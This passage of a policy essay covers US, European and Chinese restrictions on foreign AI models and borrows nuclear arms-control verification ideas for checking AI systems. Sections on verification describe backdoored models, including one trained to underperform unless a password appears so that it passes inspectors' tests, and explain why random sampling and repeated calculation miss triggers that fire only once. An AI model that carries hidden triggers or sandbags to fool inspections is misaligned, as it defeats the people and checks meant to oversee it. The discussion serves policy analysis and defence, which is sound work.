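An agency had to apply in writing within 60 days of the order and give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a mission-critical function or on the national interest. It could propose other ways to reduce the risk, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, would approve or reject the request. Perfect isolation would apparently not be enough if the agency could do its work with another model.

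The 60 days, counted from 24 July, ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public could read the order. A supplier that first heard of the order in October could therefore no longer ask its agency to apply. It is also unclear what an agency should do if it discovers a need for DeepSeek in 2027. DHS encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic, log more activity and flag anything unusual until they had removed everything, but these measures also mainly protect data.

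The order may also hamper the government's own testing. CAISI belongs to a civilian department and has run DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so it seems to need an exception to continue. Congress avoided this problem when it barred DeepSeek from intelligence systems in December 2025. According to the policy database AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, that law makes exceptions for research and national security, with standards for limiting the risk.

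### China's reply

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and said it ignored a consensus between the two countries' leaders. Neither ministry addressed the points about data, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

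Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that the order would do little to limit the spread of Chinese models because anyone can download them and run them independently. Ma was talking about market share, but the ability to run the models independently is also the best answer to the American worry about data.

The United States' treatment of one of its own companies gives some support to China's complaint about national security. In early 2026 the Defense Department disputed the limits that Anthropic places on how customers use Claude. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that an appeals court backed the department, based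 on a broad reading of the same 2018 law that DHS used against DeepSeek. The case weakens the charge of discrimination against Chinese companies, but it shows that the government can exclude a supplier over a policy dispute without finding any flaw in the product.

Diplomacy also affects which companies governments restrict. OODA Loop's *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* summarises a Reuters report that an American committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, but that the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Because American restrictions partly reflect relations with China, they are an imperfect guide for a foreign ministry trying to judge which products are dangerous.

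### Restrictions on the app, the service and the weights

Other governments acted earlier, and several imposed lighter restrictions. In February 2025, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek's online service on their computers. A few days earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The authority had first asked what data the company collected and where it stored it, and DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

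Virginia's governor barred state employees from downloading or using "DeepSeek's AI" on state devices, and barred everyone from doing so over the state's wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* reports that the governor's reasons included unencrypted data, possible access by the Chinese government, and the model's weakness against jailbreaks. The jailbreak weakness is in the model's weights, so a self-hosted copy would have it too.

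| Measure | App and online service | Self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek must stop processing Italians' data | No restriction |
| South Korean ministries, February 2025 | No access from the ministries' computers | No stated restriction |
| Virginia, February 2025 | Ban on state devices and networks | Ban on state devices, it seems |
| DHS, July 2026 | Ban in civilian agencies | Ban without an exception, it seems |

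Small differences in wording determine whether a restriction covers a model's weights. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, a US Senate bill would remove the DeepSeek "application" from executive agencies, along with any later application or service from its parent, High Flyer. A government lawyer could reasonably argue that weights running in someone else's software are neither an application nor a service. Legislators could prevent such arguments by writing separate rules for the app, the hosted service and the weights.

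### Why Europeans worry about American law

European governments have similar fears about American providers, mainly because of two laws. The first is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed after Microsoft refused to give prosecutors emails stored in Ireland. A provider under American jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. Prosecutors generally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of messages. If Anthropic or Amazon can retrieve a European ministry's prompts, such a warrant can cover them even if they are stored in Frankfurt.

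The second is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American intelligence agencies compel American companies to help them collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A secret court approves the general procedures once a year, but no judge approves individual targets. The agencies don't need a criminal investigation to justify collection, because information about foreign affairs also qualifies. For example, a foreign health ministry's prompts might describe the illness of its head of government, which could plausibly interest the agencies.

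In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because section 702 did not limit surveillance of Europeans to what was necessary and gave them no effective remedy. The United States then promised tighter limits and a new review body, and it and the EU made another agreement in 2023. A lower EU court upheld that agreement in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

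In June 2025, a Microsoft executive in France told a French Senate committee under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He added that such a transfer had never happened.

An American company can challenge its government's demands for data in court, as Microsoft did when it fought the warrant for emails stored in Ireland through three levels of the American courts. A Chinese company has no court independent of the ruling party in which to resist an intelligence request. This difference should reassure a company worried about arbitrary demands more than a ministry whose government American agencies may lawfully spy on. The ministry would probably never learn of a section 702 order, so it could not challenge one.

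Self-hosting would keep a ministry's prompts away from American companies, but European hospitals and ministries have often found it hard to leave American hosts. France put its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud, and in 2020 the country's highest administrative court acknowledged that American authorities might demand the data. The health minister promised to move the platform within two years, but it was still with Microsoft in 2025.

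### Fear of being cut off

The European complaint concerns loss of service as well as access to data. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him in February 2025. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court later chose to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

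Microsoft has tried to calm such fears by promising European governments that it would challenge any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe in court. It also promised to store copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could keep the services running if it lost the case.

A promise to keep a stored copy of the model is worth more than a promise to fight a shutdown order in court. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June 2026 order on Fable 5 but still switched the model off the same evening. A provider that sues would probably have to obey the order while the case continues, and a hospital cannot wait months for a ruling. A stored copy could keep the service going if the partners had already practised running it and had enough computers. Customers can check both conditions before a crisis, unlike how hard a provider will fight in court.

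The equivalent for a closed model such as Claude would be to leave an encrypted copy of its weights with a trusted third party, who would release it if the service stopped, an arrangement that open-weight models don't need. Anthropic would be reluctant to take the risk, and an American export order might forbid the release.

### Europe's treatment of suppliers

The EU handles the two countries' suppliers differently. In 2020 it recommended that member states assess 5G suppliers' ties to foreign governments and restrict high-risk suppliers, but it left the decision to each state. In 2023 the European Commission said that the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers. By then only ten states had used their powers against high-risk suppliers.

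In January 2026 the Commission proposed to make such restrictions binding. Under the proposal, it could designate countries that raise cybersecurity concerns and exclude high-risk suppliers from sensitive technology in critical sectors. Mobile operators would have three years to remove those suppliers' equipment. The proposal does not name a country, but its history suggests that China is the main target.

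Europeans have mostly tried to change who controls the services that American cloud companies provide. France's SecNumCloud label requires a host to have its headquarters in the EU and caps the voting rights of non-EU shareholders. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, earned the label in December 2025 for a cloud that runs on Google's technology. As in the TikTok joint venture, control is separated from the foreign parent. Thales's staff operate the machines, so an American court would have to obtain the data through a company it has no authority over. But S3NS still needs updates from Google, so the arrangement supports claim 1 more than claim 5, continued supply.

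The Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 is meant to measure such differences. Buyers grade a cloud from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives, including its exposure to foreign law, where its components come from and whether it could keep running without outside help. Separate grades are more informative than a single label of "sovereign" or "foreign", because a service can do well on one objective and badly on another. But the grades cover only the host, so they do not help a buyer judge the model that runs on it.

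### China's limits on foreign models

China, by contrast, restricts models to stop them from saying things the Communist Party does not allow. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow content rules, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Regulators can have foreign services blocked if they do not comply. American providers also keep Chinese users out. OpenAI cut off access to its API from China in 2024, and a year later Anthropic barred companies that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate.

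These rules can apply to model weights as well as hosted services. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee told companies that build on another developer's model to use one registered with the authorities. A Chinese start-up that built on an unregistered Meta model would not meet that standard, even if it ran the model in Shanghai and no data left the country. The 2023 rules exempt companies that use a model only internally, which would fit an aim of controlling what the public reads.

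The same standard shows what a test-based system can look like. It required developers to maintain at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it was supposed to refuse. The first category of unacceptable content was anything that violates "core socialist values". The procedure is clear and repeatable, but a model could pass it partly because of censorship that American testers count as a defect.

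### Exclude, test or use?

An August 2026 article in Just Security takes a middle position in the American debate. It argues that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies, and that the government cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. It therefore recommends that the government test models, publish the results and turn them into standards before imposing restrictions. When the article appeared, DHS had signed the DeepSeek order but had not published it.

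The proposed standards would be voluntary at first, because NIST cannot make them binding. Contracts could later require them, as defence contracts now do with NIST's guidelines for protecting sensitive government information. Just Security puts the cost of regular testing at $60 million a year. It also recommends joint assessments with allies, so that Beijing could not easily dismiss the results as American protectionism.

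It offers the Kaspersky ban and a January 2025 rule on internet-connected cars as precedents for the restrictions themselves. The car rule prohibited a category of technology from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Regulators who followed the car rule's example could use test results to decide which models and uses to restrict, for instance keeping Chinese models out of power stations while allowing them in video games. This approach fits the evidence better than a ban on a named company, since the harm from a hidden trigger depends mainly on what the model controls.

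One weakness of the Just Security proposal is that the government would draft the standards with American AI developers, whose models compete with the Chinese models being tested. The proposal also predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. The tests would penalize ideological alignment with a foreign adversary but not with Washington. A third country might find the tests for hijacking and jailbreaks useful but consider the political tests no more neutral than China's.

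Some of the proposed restrictions would not protect users. Just Security proposes to "degrade" Chinese developers by denying them chips and stopping distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. In September 2026, American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distillation, saying they had extracted billions of tokens from American models. If that is true, American companies have a serious grievance, but distillation does not make a clinic's patients less safe, so the ministry can leave the matter to the two countries.

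Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a permissive view, telling Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used." Nvidia and other technology companies also objected when the General Services Administration, which buys for the American government, drafted a contract clause that could exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia profits when more people run models on their own chips, whoever trained the models. Huang may still be right about the value of open weights, but his remark does not address behaviour planted in a model.

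A provider's jurisdiction seems to me a good reason to avoid its hosted service, but a weaker reason to reject weights that a user can isolate, study and keep. The ministry should decide task by task whether to use such weights. It should accept Kimi for summaries that staff can check against the record, but not let it control drug doses. It should apply the same rule to American open-weight models.

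A small country could also join others in commissioning their own tests, with questions that neither the American nor the Chinese government had chosen. These countries might need permission from both Anthropic and the American government to examine more of Claude than its replies.

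## Could rival states verify each other's AI systems?

Governments can bargain for access that no single customer would get. In nuclear arms control, they have worked for decades on how to check an object that its owner will not let them examine. Researchers are now adapting the methods developed for this to AI.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by Norway and the United Kingdom on their research into verifying that a state has dismantled a warhead, distinguishes trust from confidence. Two states that trust each other very little may still be confident that each would notice if the other cheated. The health ministry wants the same kind of confidence in a foreign model.

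### A box that answers yes or no

Suppose a state has promised to dismantle a warhead, and inspectors want to check that a container holds one. They are not allowed to look inside, because they might learn how to build a nuclear weapon. They can use an information barrier, a device that takes a measurement, keeps it hidden, and shows only the answer to an agreed question.

The British-Norwegian device measures gamma rays, whose energies show which forms of plutonium are present. Weapons-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, so a small computer calculates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and compares it with an agreed threshold. The inspectors see only a pass or a fail, not the ratio, which may itself be secret.

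A pass shows that the container holds weapons-grade plutonium, but not that the plutonium is part of a warhead. The inspectors would need other evidence for that, such as seals and records that trace the container to a military base.

Both sides also need to trust the device. The host will fear that a device supplied by the inspectors secretly stores the full measurement, and the inspectors will fear that one supplied by the host passes everything. *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics* (Chambers, 2020) lists how to trust equipment from the other party among the problems inspectors face.

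Britain and Norway tried designing the device together. According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, they began with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that is not used in warheads, so that both teams could discuss everything freely. They used standard electronic parts and wrote the software twice to find out which version was easier to check. One version needed a compiler, and the other used assembly language, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions. In 2012 they tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and then improved its accuracy. In 2015, eight years after the project began, the two governments still described the device as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

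Random selection can also reassure the inspectors. The host could build ten identical devices, and the inspectors could pick one at random to inspect the warhead and take the other nine home to dismantle. A host that had rigged one device would have only a one-in-ten chance of getting it used. Otherwise, the inspectors would probably find it. Inspecting the chosen device afterwards is harder, because it has processed secret data and the host won't want it to leave the site. The host might let inspectors examine it there after destroying its memory.

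Inspectors and hosts can also lose confidence in each other over how they check the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an inspecting team that expected to decide which equipment to accept without giving its reasons. The host team wanted an equal say, partly because a badly run check could make the hosts look as if they were cheating. The inspectors found the hosts' questions intrusive, and their refusals to answer made the hosts doubt the inspectors' sincerity.

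### Why the inspectors left without a plan

In December 2010, Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The British team played the nuclear-armed country "Torland" and the Norwegians played inspectors from "Luvania". The inspectors had to learn how a storage building worked, then plan how to seal containers and where to use the radiation detector. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help.

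The hosts described the building ambiguously and would not provide its plans or explain how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not tell whether someone could remove material by another route or whether the seals would work. They also worried that the hosts could fool the detector. They left without a suitable inspection strategy.

Norway and the United Kingdom both wanted the exercise to succeed, and neither was trying to cheat. They concluded that inspectors need a good deal of background information to interpret a measurement. An AI inspector would have the same difficulty if a provider allowed tests of a model but would not explain how the model was trained or where it was in use.

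### Three proposals for AI

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the broadest of the AI proposals. It examines how states could check that others were obeying agreed rules on training and using AI. Equipment in each state's data centres would record hashes of the data, code and weights that the chips process. The state would later take the originals to a neutral data centre, which would confirm that they matched the hashes and test whether they complied with the rules. Other states would learn only the result.

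The hashes could come from the confidential mode of existing AI chips or from new devices on the network. Harack and colleagues estimate that the network devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. They think states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

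Baker and colleagues, who published their scheme the same year, focus on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three involve hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying.

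The power sensors would help inspectors find undeclared work. Inspectors would rerun part of the work a state had declared, estimate how much computing all of the declared work required, and compare this with the data centre's power use. A large gap would suggest that the chips had also done other work.

The checks that rely on people need little new technology, but whether they work depends on how many people know about any cheating and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the hardware checks until researchers make substantial progress.

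The most detailed design of the three is a 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI-safety organisation. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to avoid any need for a chip that both sides trust:

1. A glass splitter copies the light in the data centre's network cables to a tap, which hashes the traffic and sends out only the hashes. The owner receives the same hashes and recalculates them, to make sure the tap reveals nothing else.
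2. The owner keeps the original traffic.
3. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random, and the owner feeds the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers in the same building.
4. One computer cluster comes from each side and one from a third party. Each checks the hashes, repeats the AI work and looks for broken rules.
5. A result leaves the isolated group only if all three clusters agree, and both states see it.

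Both sides still have to inspect the splitters and other simple optical parts, but these contain no software. A state can repeat the work even on a powerful chip it distrusts. The state gives the chip the inputs but not the owner's claimed answer, so the chip cannot copy it.

The results have to match exactly, but rounding makes AI calculations hard to reproduce. Cankaya's solution is to record details such as the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip processed together. With these details, other hardware can imitate the original rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights.

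| Proposal | What inspectors would check | Who would own the equipment | What exists | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Records of how a state trained and used its models | Each state owns its data centres, and both control a neutral one | Chips with a confidential mode | A few years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues | Whether declared work is genuine and accounts for all the chips | Each state owns its chips, and both vet the monitoring devices | Ways to question staff and protect whistleblowers | No dates or prices in the summary |
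| Cankaya | Random samples of network traffic | The owner keeps its AI chips, and each side supplies its own checking computers | Commercial network taps, but no complete system | Weeks or months to install, for under 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally under 1% |

Cankaya's figures are requirements for an acceptable system, not forecasts.

### What a model's users could borrow

All three proposals mainly verify rules about training and computing, such as a ban on using an unapproved model, but the ministry wants to know whether a particular model contains planted behaviour. The ministry could still borrow the idea of the information barrier. Schnabl and colleagues' attested audits already resemble one, because they would test Claude on secret questions and release only the overall result.

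That result would be less informative than the answer about plutonium. Physicists know which gamma rays weapons-grade plutonium emits, but nobody knows of a similar signature for planted behaviour. Cankaya lists backdoor detection as an unsolved problem.

Harack and colleagues describe how a state could cheat on an agreement that limits what models can do. The state could train a model with a backdoor, so that it performs badly unless the prompt contains a password, and the model would then pass the inspectors' tests. Inspectors might find the password in the training code or data, but the code may be the developer's most valuable secret. The two sides would have to keep proposing ways to check the code without revealing it, and Harack and colleagues do not know where that process would end.

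Models are also much easier to copy than warheads. States can count warheads, and destroying one leaves one fewer. A state that deletes a model's weights may have kept a copy elsewhere, and it would have great difficulty proving that it hadn't. Easy copying is more helpful to a buyer, because all copies with the same hash are identical. Inspectors have to measure each warhead separately, but one thorough test of Kimi's weights would cover every hospital that uses them.

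Updates reduce this advantage. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about seven months after CAISI's assessment of K2 Thinking. A treaty that takes years to negotiate would have to cover models that do not exist yet, and inspectors would have to test each new version.

The proposals could be more useful after someone finds suspicious behaviour. For example, if DeepSeek had given inspectors hashes of R1's training data during training, it could not show a cleaned-up version to anyone investigating the insecure code the model writes. Investigators could look for examples that taught the behaviour and find out when they were added. They would still have to work out who added them and why.

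### When is cheating worth the risk?

A check can discourage cheating without being certain to catch it. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who considered opponents that cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. Such an opponent will be deterred if:

`chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain`

Suppose a provider could earn $50 million by planting a behaviour in its model, but would lose $5 billion in business if anyone proved it. Cheating would lose money on average if the chance of proof were above 1 per cent.

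Random sampling can catch frequent cheating with few checks, because the number needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. Cankaya estimates that a company with 200,000 AI chips could use 100 of them to produce about 11,000 zero-knowledge proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights. A day without a failed proof would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 0.03 per cent of the replies broke the rules.

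Sampling is much less useful against a backdoor, which may activate only once. Even if the sample included the bad summary, repeating the calculation would reveal nothing wrong, because the approved model produced it.

Several different checks can be much stronger than one. Harack and colleagues give the example of a cheat with a 20 per cent chance of evading one check and a 5 per cent chance of evading another. If the checks have unrelated weaknesses, the chance of evading both is only 1 per cent. But two backdoor scanners that both look for memorised phrases would probably miss the same backdoors.

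Inspectors can also retest published weights as detection methods improve. Moonshot cannot recall Kimi's weights, so anyone who planted a backdoor in them risks being exposed by scanners invented later. Anthropic could accept a similar risk if it left copies of Claude with a third party as insurance against a shutdown and allowed future tests on them. Without such an arrangement, evidence of a backdoor in a closed model could disappear when the provider deletes the old version.

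The threat of detection deters cheating less when whoever orders it doesn't bear the consequences. If an intelligence agency orders a provider to plant a backdoor and the backdoor is discovered, it is the provider that loses customers. The agency's government might also value the backdoor most in a war, when it would no longer care about trade or its reputation.

Inspectors also have to tell cheating from accidents. According to Cankaya, a failed check might come from a deliberate violation, a faulty program or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. Treating every failure as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, but a cheater could blame every failure on a fault. Cankaya therefore recommends measuring how often honest systems fail and agreeing in advance how to investigate failures. A provider accused of planting a backdoor could deny it even more plausibly, because an outsider could have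 created the backdoor by putting poisoned pages on the internet.

### What a single buyer lacks

States keep agreements partly because they expect to deal with each other again. If they inspect each other often and can punish a violation quickly, each has less to gain from cheating. A single inspection before a purchase doesn't create this incentive, because the provider knows when the checking will end.

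Arms-control partners can also offer each other inspections in return. Norway hosted practice inspections in 2008 and 2009 before its team acted as inspectors in Britain. The health ministry has no advanced model to show Moonshot or Anthropic, but the Chinese and American governments have more to trade. American companies use Chinese models, and China has demanded explanations from Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, so each government might let the other inspect some of its country's products in exchange for similar access. Both would first have to decide that this mattered more than any secret access they have or hope to get.

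Countries that buy models could gain influence by acting together. For example, thirty health ministries could refuse to buy any model that a joint testing body had not examined, and stop using any that failed. The provider would also have a reason to cooperate that a state hiding weapons lacks, because it wants to sell its product.

Such a body would not need members that build leading models. Norway has no nuclear weapons but helped design the information barrier. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) includes countries with and without nuclear weapons. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* reports that participants concluded several countries should be able to monitor a dismantlement jointly without learning secrets, although difficult problems remained.

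### Neutral ground

A joint body could test Kimi's open weights anywhere, but it could test Anthropic's closed weights only in a place that both it and Anthropic trusted. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre in a third country. Both sides would inspect the building and its equipment, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines if someone attacked the data centre.

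The tests themselves could reveal secrets. In one of Harack and colleagues' examples, an inspector asks whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, and learns of a weakness in the other side's defences. The model's owner would therefore want to check the tests before allowing them. But an owner who saw the exact questions could prepare the model to pass, so a third party might have to vet the tests instead.

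If automatic tests could not settle a dispute, a human expert could study the material inside the data centre and send out a single yes or no. Unlike a computer's memory, the expert's cannot be wiped afterwards, so in the most extreme version the expert would spend years living and working in isolation. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most cases.

They believe construction of a neutral data centre could begin immediately, but nobody has publicly shown how to make one secure enough. They know of no civilian AI data centre thought able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. A data centre holding the weights of several leading models would be an obvious target, so Anthropic would have good reason not to put its own weights there.

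### The case for doubt

Much of the evidence for scepticism comes from these proposals themselves. Cankaya reports that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Advanced AI chips are far less suitable. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can examine all the transistors in one without destroying it, or prove that two chips are identical. A state that took nine out of ten chips home to dismantle would therefore learn less about the tenth than it would with simple radiation detectors.

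The political history is also discouraging. Negotiators took decades to work out how to verify a ban on chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have to examine civilian companies and might learn their trade secrets. AI companies could make the same objection. Harack and colleagues write that, on a pessimistic reading, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology for which they had no substitute.

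Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs the checks. A government that could inspect every large AI computation might misuse that ability at home. They therefore want to limit inspections to the largest projects and require several parties to approve any enforcement.

Cankaya's design partly addresses the objection about electronics, because each side relies on its own computers. The design is still a draft, and nobody has built the whole system or had skilled attackers try to defeat it. The objection about military technology is weaker for civilian products, since states might accept less certainty about a hospital's model than about a rival's weapons. A joint testing body could start with open-weight models, without waiting for an agreement between the United States and China.

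Neither answer helps inspectors recognise planted behaviour. The British-Norwegian device had to settle one precise question about one metal, and it was not ready for real inspections after eight years. A testing body would have to decide what counts as planted behaviour in a model that answers questions on almost any subject, and then look for it without knowing what triggers it.
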